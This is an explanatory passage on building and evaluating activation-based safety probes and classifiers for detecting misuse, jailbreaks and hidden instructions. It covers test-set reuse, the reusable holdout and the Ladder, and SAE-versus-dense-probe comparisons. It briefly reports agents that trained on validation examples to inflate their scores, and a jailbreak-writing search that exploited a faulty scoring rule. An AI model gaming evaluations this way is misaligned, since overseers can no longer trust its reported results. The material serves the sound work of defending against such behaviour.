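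The bootstrap correction also has limits. Computing an AUC from the table mixes scores from probes trained in different rounds, so the scores must share a scale. The method also assumes that the table holds every candidate and that a fixed rule picks the winner. If a developer reads the mistakes of the first 50 probes and invents a 51st, the table will include that probe, but not the one the developer would have invented after seeing mistakes on other prompts. The correction therefore suits a grid of settings better than an open-ended search.

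*Just Add Data*, a paper on software that applies the correction automatically, describes the correction as removing the need for an external test set, provided the classifier is used on data with the same distribution as its training data. Safety classifiers seldom meet that condition.

### A wide search for a Gemini probe

The most detailed example of a wide search for a safety probe comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose work led to the misuse probes in Gemini. They wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a single layer, halfway through the model, so their candidate probes differed mainly in architecture and seed.

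The nine kinds of data included ordinary benign prompts, "hard negatives" (harmless security questions that resemble attacks), short attacks, attacks that build up over several turns, jailbreaks, and attacks hidden in long prompts. The long benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

Training used 3,175 prompts, all short to avoid the extra computation that long ones require. For validation, their overview lists only short benign prompts (8,283) and short attacks (483). An appendix also gives validation counts for five other kinds of prompt, but it is unclear whether those prompts affected any choice. All nine kinds appear in the test set, which they deliberately made different from the validation set. For example, none of the short benign prompts in the validation set were about coding, while all of those in the test set were.

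To combine these results into one number, they took a weighted average of the error rates:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the error rate on one kind of prompt. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. If a probe flags 1% of the ordinary benign validation prompts and misses 10% of the attacks, its validation loss is (50 × 1 + 5 × 10)/55 = 1.8%. False alarms on ordinary benign prompts have ten times the weight of missed attacks because nearly all real traffic is harmless. They set each probe's alarm threshold to minimise this loss on the validation data.

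The table gives their test results for six probes, all trained on short prompts.

| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
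| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, scored by maximum | Highest single token for each set of learned weights | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.50% |
| Automated search | Maximum and minimum over tokens, with learned gates | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |

The published losses match the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the loss would be about 4.2% for the rolling attention probe and 12.3% for the averaged linear probe. The three best probes in the table would keep the same order.

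The results in the table differ because a single harmful request among a million tokens hardly changes an average over all of them but can dominate a ten-token window. A team that tried only averaged linear probes could not have solved this problem by tuning the penalty.

### Seeds and architectures

Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with the seed of median validation loss. The median improvement was only 0.003, because two unstable architectures accounted for most of the average. For one architecture, the chosen seed had a slightly higher test loss than the median seed.

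Changing the architecture mattered far more than changing the seed. They report that, with median seeds, test loss fell from 0.064 for the averaged linear probe to 0.025 for the best architecture. (Their appendix gives 0.027 for the best median seed, which makes little difference.) They advise developers to work on architectures before seeds.

Part of this gap may come from a weak baseline. On public classification datasets with a smaller model, their own linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They explain that they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes. The best architectures reached 0.975, so most of their apparent advantage over the linear probe on those datasets came from its poor training. In the cyber experiments, better training could hardly have fixed a probe that averages over a million tokens, but it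 might have narrowed the gap on short prompts.

The seed experiment also gives a rare measurement of the effect of choosing seeds on test data. Over the ten architectures in the appendix, the seed with the lowest test loss beat the median seed by 0.021 on average. If the team had picked its seeds on the test set, it would have reported nearly three times the improvement it got. Some of the extra improvement may be real, because the validation set contained fewer kinds of prompt and may have missed better seeds. But a team can't tell from test scores alone how much of it is luck.

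Kramár and colleagues trained 100 seeds per architecture. Comparing only the best seed from each could easily mislead, because a seed may come out best by luck, so they compared the whole procedure of training 100 seeds and keeping the best. For each architecture, they repeatedly resampled the 100 recorded seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation loss in each sample, and noted its test loss. They then calculated how often one architecture's test loss was lower than another's.

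The rolling attention probe beat both linear probes in every resample and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6%. It beat the probe from the automated search in 51% of resamples and the version of itself scored by maximum in 48%. The data therefore support a group of good architectures but no single best one.

These percentages account only for variation across random seeds. Every resample uses the same test prompts, so 99.6% is not the probability that the rolling attention probe would do better on a new collection of prompts.

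### An automated search of 2,500 architectures

Kramár and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the system generated and scored about 2,500 architectures. The researchers then took the program with the lowest validation loss at an early point in the run and the one with the lowest at the end, and retrained both on the final training data.

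The search closed about half the gap in test error between the original attention probe and a perfect one, but test error improved less than the validation curve would suggest. The researchers believe that much of the large early drop in validation error came from noise, because some seeds happen to suit the weighted metric. To reduce this noise, they trained several seeds of each program. Noise may not be the whole explanation, since the search used an earlier metric (the largest of several weighted error rates instead of their average) and different training data.

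An automated search can exploit mistakes in the scoring rule as well as noise. Some early AlphaEvolve runs meant to write better jailbreaks produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success. An untouched test set doesn't protect against this if the team scores it by the same faulty rule.

The validation data for the architecture search also included some long prompts that were otherwise used only for evaluation. According to the main text, the search left out long benign prompts, but an appendix lists a weight of 40 for false alarms on them. If the appendix is right, the reported 1.7% false-alarm rate on such prompts may be too low. Each extra percentage point would add about 0.44 points to the test loss, so a false-alarm rate of 2.7% would raise the program's loss from 2.53% to nearly 3%, which is worse than the rolling attention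 probe's.

Kramár and colleagues doubt that this contaminated their results much, because the same architecture did well on a different model and different datasets. That is good evidence that the architecture works in general, but it is little evidence about false alarms on million-token prompts, because those datasets didn't contain any.

### Where test results guided the choice

Kramár and colleagues chose seeds and thresholds on validation data, but they named the rolling attention probe their "selected probe" only after comparing the architectures on the test set. The probe's reported test loss of 2.64% could therefore include some selection bias.

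The bias is probably small. If the test prompts are treated as a random sample, the loss has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, mostly because there are only 812 long benign prompts. Picking the probe with the lowest measured loss from three equally good, independent probes would lower the reported loss by about 0.17 points on average, and by less if the probes make the same mistakes. The researchers passed over two probes with slightly lower losses. They chose this one over the version scored by maximum because this one's results varied less between seeds. The averaged linear probe's loss is 3.5 points higher, far too much for this kind of selection to explain.

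They also changed the metric once, raising the weight on missed attacks because the original weight of 1 led to very high miss rates. They published the results under the old weights as well, where the selected probe had the second-lowest loss, so the change didn't create the probe's good result.

The other use of test data concerns cascades, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a larger classifier. The probe clears prompts that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a second. Kramár and colleagues varied the thresholds and plotted how error on test data falls as the cascade passes on more prompts. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test loss than using Flash for everything, and cost far less.

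They defend the sweep by saying that it varies only one parameter. This is reasonable if they found the best threshold pairs on validation data, as they say elsewhere, and used the test data only to vary how many queries to pass on. Neighbouring points on such a curve share most of their decisions, so picking the lowest point benefits less from chance than picking the best of many independent classifiers.

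Even so, if the curve amounted to five independent settings, its lowest point would be about 0.2 percentage points too low. Flash alone has a test loss of 2.04%, so this bias could account for part of the cascade's apparent advantage in accuracy, which is already uncertain because the error bars are wide. The bias would hardly affect the cost saving, because the probe alone handles more than 90% of the queries.

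Choosing the probe and operating point on one half of the test prompts and reporting results on the other would have avoided both problems. The standard error would have risen from about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which is still small compared with the selected probe's lead over the averaged linear probe.

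## How often a test set can be reused

The advice to test only once on untouched data is hard to follow when such data are scarce. A safety team usually has to retrain its probe for each new language model, because the activations change. Harmful examples are scarce because experts have to write and label them, so the team tends to score each new probe on the same few hundred prompts.

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and several studies have found surprisingly little harm, even though reuse in principle turns a test set into another validation set.

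### Candidates fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down $k$ probes before seeing any test results, then scores them all on $n$ test prompts. For one probe, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ probes is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large, as Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder*. Setting $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

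$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.043 for one probe and 0.070 for 480. The team can therefore be 95% confident that all 480 measured error rates, including the best-scoring probe's, are within 7 percentage points of their true values.

For a miss rate, $n$ counts only the harmful prompts. With 100 of them, the margins grow to 0.136 and 0.222. (The formula applies to averages over prompts, such as error rates. The AUC compares pairs of prompts and needs a different bound.)

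### When each candidate depends on the last score

The bound includes a factor of $k$ because the team could only have scored those $k$ probes. If the team designs its second probe after seeing the first one's score, the second probe depends on the test prompts, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it directly.

We can still get a bound by counting every probe the team might have built. Suppose each test result is only "better" or "not better". There are then two possible second probes, four possible third probes, and so on, for a total of $2^{480}-1$ possible probes over 480 rounds. Using that number for $k$ gives a margin of 0.41, which is too wide to be useful. Numerical scores make the count even larger because they have more than two possible values.

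Blum and Hardt demonstrate this danger with a simple attack. An attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each prompt. With 480 submissions and 1,000 prompts, the attacker keeps about 240, which are right 51.3% of the time on average. Their majority vote is right on about 65% of the test prompts but only 50% of new ones. The best single submission of the 480 would score about 55% on the test prompts.

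An honest team can overfit the test set without submitting random labels, by keeping every feature that does well on it and then combining them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 features of pure noise. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

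### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the team and its test set, which they call the holdout. The program works as follows:

1. The team submits a probe.
2. The program calculates the probe's error rate on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the training error rate.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout error rate with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
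5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. This noise keeps any single holdout example from affecting the answers much, so the team can't fit its probes to individual examples.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, if the holdout is large enough, all the answers are probably close to the true error rates until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them involve probes that overfit.

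The guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout examples for 100 queries, a budget of one, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. With looser settings, 10,000 holdout examples were enough for the program to prevent overfitting in their noise experiment. When they made 20 of the features weakly informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

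A linear probe with thousands of weights often classifies its training prompts perfectly, so its training and holdout error rates will nearly always differ by more than the threshold, and nearly every query will use up some of the budget. A team could instead compare the holdout error rate with a validation error rate. Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee holds regardless of where the estimate compared with the holdout comes from.

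### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler method for competitions, in which participants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their best scores:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01.
2. A participant submits predictions, and the organiser calculates their error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this is lower than the participant's previous best by more than the step size, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the step.
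4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

An error rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so the participant sees few new scores no matter how often they submit. However, they get no score for a submission that fails to improve on their best, and the guarantee covers only the best score so far.

That guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With 1,000 prompts and 480 submissions, the best choice of step size gives a margin of about 0.35. Reducing the margin to 0.070, the value for 480 probes fixed in advance, would take more than 100,000 prompts.

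For practical use, Blum and Hardt recommend replacing the fixed step with the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. If two probes disagree about 60 of 1,000 prompts, the new probe has to make at least eight fewer mistakes. They tested this version on 1,785 submissions to a machine-learning competition run by Kaggle. The rankings hardly changed, so the method did little harm to honest participants. The method also allowed only a small bias when they attacked it with random labels.

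Later work found weaknesses that matter for safety teams. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that can cause severe overfitting when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a company's engineers query the test set separately and then share what they learned, the company effectively has several accounts.

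*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether each submission beat the previous best, and that stops after a set number of submissions or improvements. Allowing at most 50 submissions and seven improvements leaves far fewer possible sequences of answers, so the bound is much tighter. The table compares the margins for 1,000 test prompts at 95% confidence.

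| Procedure | Submissions | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One probe fixed in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| Probes fixed in advance | 50 | 0.062 |
| Probes fixed in advance | 480 | 0.070 |
| "Better" or "not better", at most seven improvements | 50 | 0.105 |
| Ladder with a fixed step | 480 | 0.35 |
| "Better" or "not better", no limit on improvements | 480 | 0.41 |

All these margins are conservative. When error rates are low, a tighter form of the bound can narrow them by up to about half.

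### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

These bounds cover the worst case, but ordinary researchers aren't trying to attack their own test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after almost ten years of heavy use. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing models on the new test sets.

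Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. This suggests that researchers had not been fitting their models to the old test images. If they had, later models should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because their designers had seen more results.

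Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new candidate images.

Kaggle competitions offer a more direct test. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition, and Kaggle uses another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared results on the two parts in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

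There were exceptions. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons in particle-physics data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also identifies competitions with large gaps between public and final scores.

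One likely reason for the generally good results is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Luck therefore adds little to the score of the one chosen, as with the correlated probes described earlier. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, that a researcher who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the old one is effectively using the Ladder.

### Many private variants

Chatbot Arena shows how much a test can mislead when developers choose which results to publish. Users of this public leaderboard compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

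To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that difference may be real.

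They also simulated the advantage of submitting more variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The leaderboard's operator objects, in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the original plot used an arbitrarily chosen variance and had nothing to do with real Arena data. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

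The experiment with identical copies gives a rough estimate of the gain from luck without relying on the disputed simulation. If the 20-point margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points. This gain is well below the disputed figures but enough to move a model up several places. More votes would reduce it.

### Automated search

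An automated agent can query a test set far more often than a person can, so the reassuring results from human competitions may not apply to agents. Bertran and colleagues had Claude-based agents search for good models on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting which answers people prefer. The agents ran for up to several hundred rounds and saw only the validation scores, not the examples. Scores on a separate holdout stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

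The agents did as well or slightly better on the holdout in all eight tasks when "better" or "not better" replaced the numerical scores.

The results were very different when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. For several tasks, the researchers also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens in normal work.

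Tuning can also do harm without such deliberate misuse. Bertran and colleagues cite a large reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), who found that overfitting from tuning was common but usually mild. Occasionally it was bad enough that the tuned settings did worse than simple defaults.

### Small sets of harmful prompts

Safety classifiers lack some of the conditions that probably protected these benchmarks. The main experiments by Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation examples for each classification task, while a safety team may have 200 harmful test prompts. If the true miss rate is 10%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.1 percentage points with 200 prompts and 0.4 points with 5,000. Chance alone can therefore produce what looks like a large improvement on the smaller set.

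The number of classes matters too. Bertran and colleagues cite Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), who showed that having many classes makes it harder to overfit by reusing a test set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but most safety classifiers only separate harmful from harmless.

Retraining for a new model doesn't remove the problem either. If a team adopted maximum pooling last year because it caught three more of the 200 harmful prompts, and this year's probe still uses it, the new probe's score on those prompts may also be partly due to luck. An automated search like the one for Gemini probes could add thousands of such choices if it used the test set.

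Probes for the same task tend to make similar mistakes, which limits the harm from reusing a test set. A team that has looked at its test set 20 times can probably still trust a large difference between two architectures. It has much less reason to trust a gain of one or two points, or to present the latest miss rate as if it came from fresh data.

### Rules for a safety team

A team can start by logging every query to the test set: which probe it scored, who saw the result, how much they saw, and what they changed afterwards. The log should include queries by automated agents and queries about earlier models. Reading the misclassified prompts reveals far more than seeing a score, so developers should move those prompts to the validation set after reading them.

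The team also needs a sealed set that it doesn't use during development. With 600 harmful test prompts, it could use 300 for regular checks and seal the other 300 until a probe is ready for release, setting the pass mark beforehand. For one probe, the margin on 300 prompts is 7.8 percentage points. If the team learns only whether each probe passed, the margin rises to 10.3 points after four release tests and 13.3 after ten. A second attempt after a failure counts as another test.

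Keeping the test prompts secret isn't enough if the organisers keep releasing scores on them. ARC Prize, which runs a competition in abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the margin of error covering all their scores at once would have been 25 percentage points.

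A team can also use calculations like these to decide when to replace its test set. If it can accept a margin of about 10 points, it would replace its 300 sealed prompts after four releases. It should score at least one probe on both the old and new sets. Otherwise, it might mistake harder prompts for a worse probe, an easy mistake given how much accuracy fell on the new ImageNet images. The team can then add the retired prompts to its training or validation data.

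An outside party can enforce these limits better than the team can. It would hold the labels and preferably the prompts, since a company's own biologists could label any prompts they saw. It would treat the whole company as one account and return only a pass or fail until the final report. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including publicly limiting the number of private variants and permanently publishing every score.

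A probe needs activations from the company's model, so either the outside party must get access to the model or the company must run the prompts on its own machines, where it could record them. A secure environment that both sides can inspect would help, but it adds cost, and the outside party would still have to store dangerous prompts safely.

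## Whether selected sparse features beat a dense probe

A team with an SAE for its language model can build a classifier from a few SAE features or train a dense probe, which uses all the activations. Supporters of SAE features expect them to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few relevant concepts has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in its training data. They also point out that people can interpret the features and notice when a classifier relies on something irrelevant.

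There are also reasons to expect dense probes to be more accurate. An SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, so its features leave out some information that a dense probe can use. If the SAE has no feature for the concept the team cares about, a few other features can only approximate it.

### Early results in favour of SAE features

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches on prompts about biological weapons. An SAE is one form of dictionary learning. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

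One study trained all its classifiers on synthetic prompts, with an L1 penalty for SAE features and an L2 penalty for dense probes. When it used each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, the SAE classifiers did about as well as or slightly better than dense probes on synthetic test sets. On a test set labelled "human", the dense probe did slightly better in the study's larger run, on Claude 3 Sonnet.

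The SAE features had their clearest advantage on synthetic prompts translated into other languages or converted to encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, and the dense probe had 0.90. However, the team had trained this SAE on a mixture that was 90% biology data, so the SAE classifier benefited from relevant text that the dense probe never saw. The team also compared several versions of the SAE classifier on the same evaluation sets, so the best version's lead may be partly due to selection bias. Bricken and colleagues call dense probes a strong baseline that may be preferable where performance matters most.

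Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage for SAE features. They trained classifiers to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages, using three versions of Google's Gemma 2. They summed each SAE feature's activations over all the tokens in a prompt, set the feature to 1 if the total exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the features.

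These classifiers achieved a macro F1 above 0.8. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it assigns an example to that class. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores across classes. The SAE classifiers often beat both a dense probe and a classifier based on word counts.

The SAE classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they used every token in the prompt, while the dense probe used only the last one. Part of their lead could therefore come from pooling over tokens, which a dense probe can do too. The result is also weak evidence about picking a few features, because each SAE classifier had at least 16,000.

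### A comparison on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collecting 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text message is spam, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a headline appeared on the front page. Their main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

They built each SAE probe in four steps:

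1. Convert the activations for each training prompt into SAE features.
2. For each feature, calculate the absolute difference between its averages on the positive and negative prompts.
3. Keep the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features.

They compared these probes with five methods that use the activations directly: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from.

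To compare the methods fairly, they used a test called the "quiver of arrows". The arrows are the methods available to a developer, who picks the one with the highest validation AUC and then measures its test AUC. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the value of having SAE probes is

$$\Delta = \text{test}\left(\arg\max_{i \in B \cup S} \text{val}_i\right) - \text{test}\left(\arg\max_{i \in B} \text{val}_i\right)$$

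For example, suppose logistic regression has the highest validation AUC of the baselines, at 0.91, and a test AUC of 0.90. An SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.89. A developer with access to the SAE probe picks it because of its higher validation AUC and gets a test AUC 0.01 lower than with logistic regression. If no SAE probe beats the best baseline on validation AUC, $\Delta$ is zero.

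With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes made up six of the eleven candidates (three SAE sizes, each with 16 or 128 features), so they would have won far more often if all eleven had been equally good.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried conditions in which they expected SAE features to help.

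| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

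The quiver was left out of the last two conditions because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so developers could not have relied on validation results to choose a method.

The scarce-data result may seem surprising, since 16 weights are easier to estimate than several thousand. But the team still has to find the right 16 features. With 1,024 balanced prompts, the luckiest of 131,072 useless features would differ between the classes by about 0.28 standard deviations, so useful features stand out. With 20 prompts, the luckiest would differ by about 2 standard deviations, and only a very strong feature would stand out. (This is a rough calculation because most SAE features are inactive on most prompts.)

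A feature that looks ideal can still fail when the data shifts. In one of the shifted tasks, which was to detect the phrase "living room", the SAE had a feature for mentions of living rooms with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase.

### Was the comparison fair to SAEs?

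The researchers chose the sparsity of the SAEs and the number of features by average test AUC across all the tasks, which they acknowledge is a slight leak of test data. This should have favoured the SAE probes, so it can't explain why they lost. The researchers also picked layer 20 after finding that the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines.

The quiver could also put SAE probes at a disadvantage. With 1,024 examples, the validation set has about 205, so an AUC near 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.02. Adding six more candidates makes it more likely that the winner is picked by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this problem, and report that the best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when they compared test scores directly. They got similar results on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, but didn't repeat the distribution-shift experiment.

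They then looked into why earlier work had been more favourable to SAE probes. On a random subset of their tasks, SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, while the baselines still used only the last token. When the researchers added a dense probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper reports 60 tasks. With so few tasks the percentages are imprecise, but they suggest that pooling over tokens accounted for much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage.

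They also tried setting features to 0 or 1, as Gallifant and colleagues had done, and performance got worse. Their setup differed from the earlier one, though, because they took maximums instead of sums and kept 128 features instead of all of them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they write that they had really wanted SAEs to win, and that promising SAE results had repeatedly misled them until they found a stronger baseline.

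### Detecting harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task closer to that of a real safety classifier in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They also included prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

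The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that didn't appear in training. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of about 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

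Part of the problem was information missing from the SAE. Dense probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, scored only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between single features and the dense probe.

This task could hardly have shown an advantage for SAEs, because an AUC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement. The result does show that a dense probe can work on jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, at least of the kinds tested. The team decided to lower the priority of SAE research because of this and other negative results.

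In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to treating the result as evidence against SAEs in particular. He thinks that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people need to detect, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts. A developer choosing a classifier doesn't need to settle this, because the dense probe was more accurate whichever explanation is right.

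Some evidence suggests that SAEs miss many concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without finding the features that produced it.

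### Different results on different models

Fomin's tests on left-out datasets gave more mixed results. Like Gallifant and colleagues, he gave the SAE classifiers all the features, so his tests compared the full set of SAE features with raw activations.

| Model | Measure | Dense probe | SAE classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
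| Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's lead in accuracy comes mostly from BIPIA, the dataset of hidden instructions. The dense probe classified 63% of BIPIA correctly and the SAE classifier 26%. Without BIPIA, the lead shrinks from about 7 points to 2.4, and the SAE classifier is more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. A team that expected few hidden-instruction attacks would have much less reason to prefer the dense probe.

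The SAE classifier may also have beaten the dense probe on Gemma-3-27B only because the alarm threshold suited it better. Fomin reports that the dense probe's AUC on this model is 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama-3.1-8B, but that its accuracy is 13.5 points lower. A probe that ranks prompts this well but misclassifies almost a third of them probably has a badly placed threshold. Comparing AUCs would be a fairer test of the features.

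Results also vary widely by type of attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, the SAE classifier caught every attack in a set of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while a dense probe on the same layer caught 29% and one on the last layer caught 65%. On average, though, the dense probe did slightly better, so a team with both classifiers might do best to compare them on the attacks it worries about most, using validation data from several sources.

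### Using readable features to find spurious cues

SAE features have been more useful for finding faults in datasets. Bricken and colleagues found that one of the features with the largest weights in their classifier responded to instructions about academic formatting. The classifier treated this feature as a strong sign that a prompt was harmless, because most synthetic prompts with such instructions were harmless. They confirmed that the same cue misled the dense probe. Cues they had looked for directly in the raw activations had much less effect on either classifier.

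Smith and colleagues found a similar fault in an early version of their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions. They say that with dense probes alone, they might never have noticed this without reading through the data. They removed such formatting differences before their main experiments. This presumably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison of AUCs understates how useful the SAE was to the project.

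Dense probes can reveal some of the same dataset faults as SAE features. In a task to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from human writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 that responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop. When the researchers ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

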